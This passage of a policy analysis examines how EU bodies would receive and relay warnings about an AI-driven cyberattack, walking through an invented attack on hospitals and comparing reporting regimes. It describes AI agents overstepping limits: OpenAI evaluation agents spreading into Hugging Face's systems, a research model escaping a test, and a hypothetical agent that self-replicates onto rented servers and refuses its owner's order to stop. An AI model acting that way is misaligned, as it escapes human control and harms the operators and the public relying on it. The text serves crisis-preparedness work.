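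The type of event also matters. If attackers used a flaw in a chatbot app to steal users' conversations, the provider would have to report an actively exploited vulnerability. It is less clear whether the provider would have to report a series of prompts that made the chatbot write malware. This could count as a vulnerability, since attackers exploit a weakness in the product. But the law mainly protects the security of the product and its users, and the malware's victims may never have used the chatbot.

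Neither law would reliably fill the gap for unreleased models. The Cyber Resilience Act also concerns products on the market, so it probably wouldn't cover a research model that escaped from a laboratory. NIS2 could apply at any stage of a model's development, but it would usually apply to the organisation that the model attacked.

### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

A government whose own specialists cannot cope with an attack can ask the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for help. ENISA operates the Reserve, which provides incident response services from trusted private security companies (ENISA, *Cyber Europe 2026*, 2026). The Commission has overall responsibility for the Reserve. CERT-EU can request the Reserve's help for the EU's institutions.

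Some countries outside the EU can also use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. Ukraine joined on 15 June 2026 and can now request emergency help against large cyberattacks (Baba Aissa, 2026, *L'Ukraine rejoint la réserve de cybersécurité de l'UE*, Numerama).

Under the Blueprint, help from the Reserve should arrive within 24 hours of a request. That is fast for an international operation, and would be useful for an attack that lasted days or left many systems to repair. The help would probably arrive too late to stop an AI agent's initial spread, since OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in well under a day.

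### What the exercises have found

The Blueprint had its first EU-wide test on 10 and 11 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). About 5,000 people took part in the exercise, called Cyber Europe. In the scenario, attackers disrupted port logistics and ships' navigation, stopped cross-border trains and used ransomware against transport authorities. They also exposed sensitive passenger information, which activists used to spread disinformation.

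The players also had to request help from the Cybersecurity Reserve, which no exercise had tested before. The choice of transport was relevant to the military. The American think tank FDD (2026) noted that the United States relies on commercially operated transport to move its forces in support of NATO allies.

In June, ENISA promised an evaluation of the exercise and an after-action report, but gave no results. It did not mention an AI model in its summary of the scenario. The exercise may have given players good practice in handling the effects of an AI-enabled attack, but there is no sign that they practised obtaining information from an AI provider.

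The published findings come from the previous exercise, which simulated attacks on energy companies in June 2024, a year before the current Blueprint. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* (2024) reported that operators and national authorities worked together efficiently on incident reports but still had difficulty indicating whether an incident could affect other countries. It also called for more attention to cross-border coordination within a sector.

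The first of these problems could considerably delay the response to an AI incident. An agent might attack companies in six countries at once, and each company might see only the attack on itself. If nobody recognised the connection, each country could handle its own significant incident separately, when the attacks should be treated together as a large-scale incident.

ENISA's after-action report also found that the players' main difficulties were unclear roles and insufficient preparation, and that teams varied greatly in their willingness to share information. Some of the confusion may have been about how to play the exercise, since ENISA recommended better training beforehand. In the report, 92% of players thought the exercise had significantly improved their readiness, though this figure reflects their confidence more than their performance.

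National cyber chiefs held a follow-up exercise using the same scenario. According to ENISA's *BlueOLEx 2024 exercise* (2024), its lessons were to inform the revision of the Blueprint then under way. The 2025 text defines roles in more detail, but only the results of the 2026 exercise could show whether that made a difference.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the July 2026 action plan

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release. It gave access to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

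Europe had reason to worry, because criminals might soon have similar tools and an American company was deciding who could use this one for defence. Even the AI Office had struggled to get access.

The Commission presented its action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July. In it, the Commission does not name Mythos but complains that access to the most capable models often depends on decisions made outside Europe, with little transparency about who qualifies. It worries that this could keep public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure from using the models in time to protect themselves.

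Most of the plan concerns preparation. According to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission wants to establish a European capacity for evaluating AI models, including their cyber abilities, and expects it to be operational in 2027. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to build a secure platform where organisations can test AI for defence. The plan also includes a campaign to repair widely used open-source software, and a competition to develop AI that helps fix vulnerabilities, because AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to repair them.

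The plan relies on existing law and adds no new legal requirements, as Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* (2026) pointed out. It contains only a few measures that bear on crisis response:

- Governments should use the option to convert services from the Cybersecurity Reserve into preventive work, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and testing defences.
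- EU networks should share information about AI-driven threats, and ENISA should explore how AI providers could contribute.
- National cyber authorities should assess the preparedness of critical infrastructure together, in cooperation with the AI Board "as appropriate".

The last measure would bring AI and cyber officials together to prepare for an attack, but not to manage one. The plan does not mention EU-CyCLONe, IPCR or the Cyber Blueprint. This is odd, because the plan is about AI and cybersecurity and appeared less than a month after the Blueprint's first major test.

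The plan also describes the danger mainly as criminals and other hostile groups misusing AI. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on the day the Commission presented the plan, and four days later its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, in an attack that no criminal had planned.

### The other blueprint

The action plan provides for a "European Blueprint for structured access to advanced AI capabilities for cybersecurity purposes". This is to be Commission guidance, prepared with ENISA, on how AI companies can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The Commission planned to finish it in the last quarter of 2026. It is separate from the Cyber Blueprint, which is the Council's guidance on managing a large cyberattack.

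The access blueprint should contain criteria for deciding who gets access, security conditions for those who get it, and a way for companies to tell the EU early about planned access programmes. It will not impose new duties on providers. If Anthropic refused to give a European electricity company access to a model, the electricity company could cite the guidance but could not use it to force Anthropic to grant access.

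The access blueprint could matter in a crisis because it should define what the EU will do if a provider or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access to an important model. Suppose European hospitals relied on an American model to detect intrusions, and the US government ordered the provider to cut them off during an attack. The hospitals would quickly need a substitute, so it would be much better to have chosen and tested one beforehand.

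The action plan does not apply these contingency measures to a withdrawal that the Commission itself requests under the AI Act. The same model could help criminals attack hospitals and help the hospitals defend themselves. Before taking it off the European market, the AI Office would need to know which defenders depended on it, and the national cyber authorities would be the obvious bodies to ask.

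## How an AI incident could pass from the AI Office to the crisis bodies

Neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Blueprint sets out how information about an incident should get from the AI Office to the people managing an emergency. The existing connections mostly run through the Commission, because the Office is part of it and the Commission takes part in most of the EU's crisis arrangements. Following one incident hour by hour is the easiest way to see how far a warning would get through those connections.

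### An invented attack on hospitals

At noon on Friday 5 March 2027, hospitals in Belgium, the Netherlands and Poland start losing access to their patient records. Criminals are using an AI agent to break into hospital networks, encrypt the records and demand money. The agent runs on a model with systemic risk, sold in the EU by an American company that has signed the Code of Practice. By 6 pm the company's staff have matched strange activity in several customer accounts to news reports about the hospitals, and they think it reasonably likely that their model is involved.

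The attack and the company are invented. The rules are those in force at the end of 2026, and Lithuania will hold the Council presidency on that date.

### Hour 6: the provider suspects its model

At 6 pm on Friday, no fixed deadline has passed. The hospitals have until noon on Saturday to send their early warnings under NIS2. The provider's earliest possible deadline under the Code is Sunday, although the Commission could argue that "without undue delay" requires a report sooner when an attack is still spreading.

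The provider may tell almost anyone, including the AI Office, the hospitals and the national response teams, and NIS2 allows voluntary reports from organisations with no duty to report. Calling the response teams would probably help most, because the provider can see which accounts the attackers used, what they told the agent to do and perhaps which hospitals they plan to attack next. But neither Article 55 nor the Code expressly requires the provider to warn victims or response teams. Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days to connect their investigations after Hugging Face announced its breach.

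The provider can also act faster than anyone else. It can close the accounts and tighten its safeguards without asking permission, which would at least slow the criminals down until they opened new accounts. The hospitals can disconnect their networks, with help from the response teams. The AI Office can do little yet beyond taking calls, and it can do that only if someone is on duty.

### Day 1: three routes out of the AI Office

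Each hospital must send its early warning to its national response team or authority by noon on Saturday. When a significant incident concerns several countries, NIS2 requires those bodies, where appropriate, to inform the other affected countries and ENISA. ENISA should therefore know about attacks in three countries by the afternoon, and somebody there may suspect they are a single attack.

The attack now counts as a large-scale cybersecurity incident, so EU-CyCLONe may activate under the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025). The Commission takes part as a full member because NIS2 covers hospitals.

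The Commission's seat in EU-CyCLONe is the AI Office's most useful route to the crisis bodies. If the provider phones the Office on Saturday morning and an official answers, the official can tell the Commission's representative in EU-CyCLONe, who can tell the national crisis authorities the same day. The official and the representative may be close colleagues, since the Office's AI safety unit belongs to DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, which also works on cybersecurity. This route is permitted, but no binding rule requires the official to call the representative, or the representative to ask whether an AI model is involved.

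*ARGUS* is the Commission's own alert system for major crises that cross borders and need action at EU level. It brings together the relevant departments and the commissioners' private offices to decide on and coordinate measures. The Commission can also use it to share information about a developing crisis or a foreseeable or imminent threat. An alert could therefore reach the health, home affairs and civil protection departments together, before the damage was clear. Using ARGUS is also optional. The Blueprint's description of it includes no trigger for AI incidents, and the AI Act does not require the Office to raise an alert when a provider reports one. ARGUS is internal, so governments would receive its information only if someone in the Commission passed it on.

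The third route is *cooperation with ENISA*, which runs the secretariats of both cyber networks and should advise them on whether an incident needs further action. The AI Office may contact ENISA directly but is not required to. The European Commission's July action plan does not set up a working channel and only asks ENISA to explore cooperation with AI providers.

Three routes are open on Saturday, and each depends on an official deciding to use it. Neither the Act nor the Blueprint makes anyone responsible for comparing the provider's phone call with the hospitals' early warnings.

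### Day 2: the first possible deadline

The provider's written report is due on Sunday 7 March if the disruption to the hospitals is both serious and irreversible. Whether it is irreversible may depend on the hospitals' backups, which staff are still checking. If the backups are intact, the provider can argue that the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches applies and that its report is due on Wednesday. The provider has to choose a deadline before it knows whether the backups are intact, so a cautious company would report on Sunday.

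If so, the provider must report the incident to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national AI authorities, but those authorities are not the ones dealing with the hospitals. Article 55 does not require the Office to forward the report to the affected governments.

The most urgent part of the report is probably the provider's recommendation. The provider might recommend, for example, that every hospital block connections from a list of addresses the agent is using. The Office would have to get that list to the people who run the hospitals' networks.

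The Office can press the provider to restrict the model's hacking abilities throughout the EU, and the Commission can use its formal powers if the provider refuses. Meanwhile, EU-CyCLONe can propose ways to limit the damage, and any of the three governments can ask the Cybersecurity Reserve for help. Lithuania can open a monitoring page on the IPCR web platform, where the Commission could post a warning.

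### What Article 78 lets the Office pass on

Article 78 of the AI Act governs what the AI Office may do with the contents of a report it receives. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code confirms that this article applies to everything signatories send.

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. They must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and public security, among other things. But the article's fourth paragraph preserves the rights and obligations of the Commission and national authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders.

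Confidentiality is therefore a weak reason to withhold an urgent warning, but Article 78 does not require anyone to give one. It preserves rights and duties that come from other laws, and the clearest instruction to share information with the cyber networks is in the Blueprint, which is not binding.

The Office would rarely need to share real secrets. A response team needs to know which model is involved, how the agent gets into systems, which addresses it uses and what the provider advises, but not the source code or the provider's internal emails. The Office could send these facts under the Traffic Light Protocol, which the Blueprint already mentions and whose labels show how widely recipients may share information. Better still, it could ask the provider to contact the response teams directly.

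The Office has less freedom with information it obtains through its newer powers over AI systems, because it may use that information only for the purposes of the Act. A lawyer could argue that protecting people from an AI system is one of those purposes, but it would be better to settle that question before an incident than during one.

The fifth paragraph lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if they have confidentiality arrangements with them. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision because the AI Office will receive information that could help protect Americans. They accept that setting up such a system has upfront costs. The system also has to be in place before an attack, because nobody will negotiate a confidentiality arrangement during one.

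It is unclear whether every useful partner would count as a regulatory authority. The UK AI Security Institute tests these models and knows a great deal about them, but it does not regulate the companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) considered incident reporting a suitable subject for regular communication between the Institute and the AI Office. It also noted that the Institute handles companies' proprietary information, while the Office is a regulator. A company might tell the Institute less if it expected the information to reach an authority that could fine it.

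Without an arrangement, the Office can still issue a warning that contains nothing confidential. In its action plan, the European Commission promotes an international network of AI institutes, but mainly to develop evaluation methods and exchange good practice. The American provider can brief its own government at any time.

### Day 5: the governments' common picture

By Wednesday 10 March the criminals have returned with new accounts, and some hospitals are still turning away emergency patients. Lithuania activated IPCR's information-sharing mode on Monday and is considering full activation. If the provider chose the later deadline, its first written report is due only now.

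Activation requires the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service to write situation reports, which is the firmest duty in the process. But the rules do not require the drafters to consult the AI Office. According to the Council of the European Union, reports from EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs network should remain the main account of the operational and technical situation, and they may feed into the reports for ministers. The AI model involved will appear in a minister's briefing if EU-CyCLONe has heard about it or if somebody in the Commission thinks to ask. The rules permit the drafters to include it, and the simplest way to ensure they do might be for the Office to phone the Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre.

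Information can also pass from the crisis bodies to the AI Office. At an IPCR roundtable in full mode, participants can identify a gap in the response and invite a particular EU body to address it and report back. For example, they could ask the Commission whether the AI Office can get the model restricted, and expect an answer at the next meeting. The invitation would not be an order, and the Commission would still need grounds under the AI Act to restrict the model, but it would find it difficult to tell 27 governments that it had not looked into the question.

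The police also need information to find the criminals. Under the Blueprint, the CSIRTs network should keep in close contact with Europol, the EU's police agency, and the two should set up contact points. Police forces can also use an emergency protocol to quickly share critical information about a major cross-border cyberattack. The provider's account records could be the best lead available. The Blueprint does not mention a role for the AI Office in this exchange, but Article 78 leaves in place any duty under national criminal law to hand over information.

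### Week 4: several inquiries into one attack

By Friday 2 April the hospitals have restored most of their records. If the provider first reported on 7 March, its next update is due by 4 April. If the hospitals sent their fuller notifications on 8 March, their final reports are due by 8 April. The AI Office may have demanded documents from the provider, and the police have opened their own cases.

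A good explanation of the attack would combine the provider's logs, which show what the agent was trying to do, with the hospitals' evidence of how it got in. ENISA could write this explanation as an incident review, working with the member state concerned and other relevant stakeholders. The AI Office and the provider could both contribute, but the review process does not require either to do so.

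The Office might also have a reason to withhold information. Evidence that would help ENISA explain the attack could be the same evidence the Commission wants to use to fine the provider, and Article 78 protects investigations as well as trade secrets. A summary that left out the contested points would probably satisfy both needs, but neither the Act nor the Blueprint contains a procedure for agreeing on one.

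### If the model had never been released

Suppose instead that the agent escaped from an internal test of a research model the company never intended to sell. The damage to the hospitals and their duties under NIS2 would be the same. EU-CyCLONe, the Cybersecurity Reserve and IPCR would still be available, because their use doesn't depend on whether a model is on the market.

The main problem is that the AI Office may not get a report. The harm might clearly qualify as a serious incident this time, for example if patients were seriously injured, but the rules for model providers probably do not cover a model that was never meant for release. The company could still tell the Office voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in July 2026. If it did not, the cyber authorities might spend days trying to stop the agent without learning what it was.

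The Commission's power to withdraw a model would not help either. If the laboratory was in the United States and would not stop the test, an American authority might be the only one able to force it to stop. A confidentiality arrangement under Article 78(5) would therefore matter much more here than in the original case.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) recommends requiring developers of the most powerful systems to document their internal use of models and their tests before release, and to make the records available to regulators in confidence. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, drew the recommendation from a discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025. The AI Office would then at least know that the model existed. It would not learn from the records that an escape was under way, so developers would also need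 to be required to report one.

### If nobody attacked a computer system

In a second variation, a company has released a model that anyone can download. An agent running on it rents servers in three member states, copies itself onto them and keeps working after its owner orders it to stop. It has not broken into anything or damaged any data.

Almost none of the cyber response applies, because this agent is a paying customer and has not caused an incident as the Blueprint defines it. No hospital or energy company has anything to report under NIS2. EU-CyCLONe has no large-scale incident to manage, and the Cybersecurity Reserve has no victim to help. Officials in those networks could still give informal advice.

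Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* makes the same point about Australia. If a model evades its operator and replicates itself, the harm comes from what the model does, not from a compromised system. Treating this as a cyber incident leaves it unclear who is in charge, brings in the wrong people and gives them the wrong plan. The argument is sound but incomplete, because cyber specialists would still be among the first people to call. They know how to trace software across networks and shut down servers.

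The AI Act doesn't fill the gap. The provider has no clear duty to report, because the agent has not yet caused a serious incident and nobody has stolen the weights, which were already public. The AI Office might still learn about the agent from outside experts. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had quietly hired specialists, including the evaluation group METR, to help it spot signs of models evading human oversight.

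The only remaining routes are the broadest ones. The Commission can use ARGUS for an imminent threat, and the presidency can activate IPCR. A warning would therefore pass from a small team in the AI Office to ambassadors or ministers, with no operational network in between to assess how serious the incident was.

It is also unclear what the ministers would do. Withdrawing the model from the market would not stop copies that were already running. The companies renting out the servers could cancel the contracts, and national courts or police might be able to force them to, depending on national law. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little research covers what to do after an AI system has started operating outside human control. He proposes a two-part framework for containing the system and neutralising the threat, and for making infrastructure and institutions resilient beforehand. *Strengthening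 Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, also recommends emergency response protocols.

The table marks each route in the three versions of the story.

| Route | Attack with a released model | Attack with an unreleased model | Loss of control, no cyber damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital to national cyber authority | Required | Required | Absent |
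| Provider to AI Office | Required | Permitted; probably not required | Permitted |
| Provider to national AI authorities | Required "as appropriate" | Permitted | Permitted |
| AI Office to other departments through ARGUS | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| AI Office to EU-CyCLONe through the Commission's seat | Permitted | Permitted | Absent, except informally |
| AI Office to ENISA | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, but only for advice |
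| AI Office's information in IPCR situation reports | Permitted; the reports are required once IPCR is active | Same | Same |
| AI Office to foreign regulators, confidentially | Permitted if an arrangement exists | Same | Same |

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Who receives the information | Deadline | Legal force | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national AI authorities | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Binding duty, voluntary Code | The Commission can demand information, restrict models and impose fines |
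| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 2 to 15 days | Binding, with little practical effect before December 2027 | The authority can act against the system |
| NIS2 | Significant incident at a covered organisation | National response team or authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Binding through national law | Response teams help victims; authorities enforce the rules |
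| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident affecting a product's security | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Binding | ENISA can alert EU-CyCLONe |
| Cyber Blueprint | Possible large-scale cyber incident | CSIRTs network, EU-CyCLONe and the Council | None for sharing information | Not binding | Coordination only |
| ARGUS | Major cross-border crisis or imminent threat needing EU action | Commission departments and private offices | None for companies | Internal Commission procedure | The Commission can use the powers it already has |
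| IPCR | Crisis with wide-ranging impact or political significance | Governments and EU institutions | None for companies | Binding procedure; activation is usually the presidency's choice | Political coordination only |

The regimes with short deadlines mostly depend on victims and product makers to report incidents, while the AI Office, which has the most power over a model provider, may be the last to hear. An AI model becoming dangerous does not by itself trigger any of the regimes.

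### Proposals for an earlier warning

Think tanks and academics have mostly written about AI incidents for governments in general, and it is hard to find a specific proposal to connect the AI Office with EU-CyCLONe or IPCR. Several of their ideas would still help at some points in the hospital story.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Three events would trigger that response immediately, before any harm was confirmed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and the developer's loss of control. The researchers borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

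They argue for an early trigger when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting damage. All three conditions could easily apply to the agent on the rented servers. Under this approach, its developer would have to raise the alarm even if nothing had yet gone wrong for anyone else.

The researchers tested their criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert and three led to no international response. One of the three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The decision not to respond may have been right on the evidence, but it shows that an early trigger does not remove the need for judgement. The triggers also depend on someone having the data. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, point out that only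 intelligence services and journalists detected some state influence campaigns, which left no signal in any developer's systems.

Arnold and Llerena suggest a less demanding rule for cases where writing a full report would get in the way of stopping the harm. The law could require just a simple notice, with the details to follow. A provider could send one on Friday evening in a few minutes, naming the model, the suspected victims and someone to call. Early suspicions are often wrong, however, and a company may fear that the Commission will later use a hasty message against it. Barring the Commission from fining companies for honest mistakes in a first notice would address much of this concern. Arnold and Llerena also think that many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, can be reported more slowly, so the quick notice should probably apply only while harm is continuing or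 likely to spread.

### Proposals for connecting the reports

Even prompt reports are of limited use if each one goes to a different office. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, run by ENISA, where an organisation could file once under NIS2, data-protection law and several other laws. The proposal did not include reports under the AI Act. Adding them would put the provider's report and the hospitals' reports in the same system. The Commission has separately proposed a more active role for ENISA, which would make the agency better able to compare them.

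A shared reporting system would attract hackers, especially if it contained details of how to get around a model's safeguards. Providers also already find it hard to be frank with one regulator, and sharing their reports more widely could make this harder. It might be better to send ENISA only a short extract about the attack and leave the rest with the AI Office.

Someone would also have to notice that separate reports belong together. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a cause and judging their combined severity, as EU rules on digital resilience already require banks and other financial firms to do. Those rules also use measurable thresholds, such as whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients or at least two member states. Officials can check these far more quickly than whether damage is irreversible. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for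 Multi-Agent AI Incidents* illustrates why grouping matters with a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers divided the work they gave Claude into small tasks that looked innocent on their own, so the harm became visible only when somebody put them together. It is hard to decide what counts as a shared cause, though. If two gangs used the same popular model in the same week, grouping their attacks might confuse investigators more than it helped them.

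The experts whose discussion The Future Society summarised also supported trusted intermediaries, which would collect reports from companies and governments and share them in anonymous or combined form. Cybersecurity already has such bodies. AI intermediaries would be good for learning about near misses, since a company could report one without telling its regulator. They would be much less useful during the attack on the hospitals, when responders would need to know exactly which model was involved and whom to phone.

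The Commission could close the most important gap on its own by instructing the AI Office to call the Emergency Response Coordination Centre and the Commission's representative in EU-CyCLONe whenever a provider reports a possible cyberattack in more than one country. This would need no new law, and the AI Office could make the call without disclosing anything that Article 78 protects. Some calls would be false alarms, but that seems acceptable.

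### Proposals for deciding and practising

The Future Society's recommendations include emergency powers with explicit thresholds, and agreement in advance about who leads. In the hospital story, such a power could let the Commission temporarily restrict a model that was contributing to a large-scale incident, without first finding an apparent infringement. Some participants in the discussion objected to precautionary requirements in general as burdensome, speculative and open to the charge of "overreach". A power to shut down a product when its maker has done nothing wrong would certainly attract that charge. A strict time limit and quick access to a court would make the power easier to defend.

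Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, recommends drafting arrangements before a crisis. It cites a climate agreement on refrigerant gases whose text existed years before governments were willing to adopt it. Similarly, when the EU restricted travel in 2021, governments could apply a measure they had already described. But the next emergency may not resemble the one a draft was written for. For example, a plan for criminals attacking hospitals would be little help with an AI agent that obeys the law and refuses to stop.

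Preparation also includes making attacks less harmful. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends measures including AI-powered defences for critical infrastructure and a high-security European data centre. Better defences might keep the hospitals open, but they would not get the provider's information to the people who needed it.

The closest thing to a rehearsal of the hospital story is a set of exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how fifteen to twenty officials in each country played members of their national cabinet in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The exercises are valuable practice for the governments that would have to make the decisions, but they are a weaker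 test of the steps between EU bodies because each country played separately. An EU exercise could use the same scenario and add a provider, the AI Office and EU-CyCLONe, with the provider's first call arriving on a Friday evening.

### Proposals for sharing beyond the EU

The Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) introduces a Future Society report that describes existing arrangements for sharing and responding to AI risks across borders as inadequate. The report proposes a network through which governments, international bodies and AI companies could detect incidents, prepare for them and respond together. According to The Future Society's *Research and insights*, two articles the organisation published on the subject in October 2026 explain how governments can build the ability to respond quickly at home and set up dedicated channels for warning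 other countries.

For the AI Office, this would mean having confidentiality arrangements and contact details ready before an attack. Some experts at the London discussion doubted that common global standards were achievable, because countries differ in how much risk they accept and in what their institutions can do. Countries could agree on a shared telephone list much more easily than on a shared definition of an incident. The list would also have been enough for the first weekend of the hospital attack, when an American official might have known something about the provider that nobody in Brussels did.
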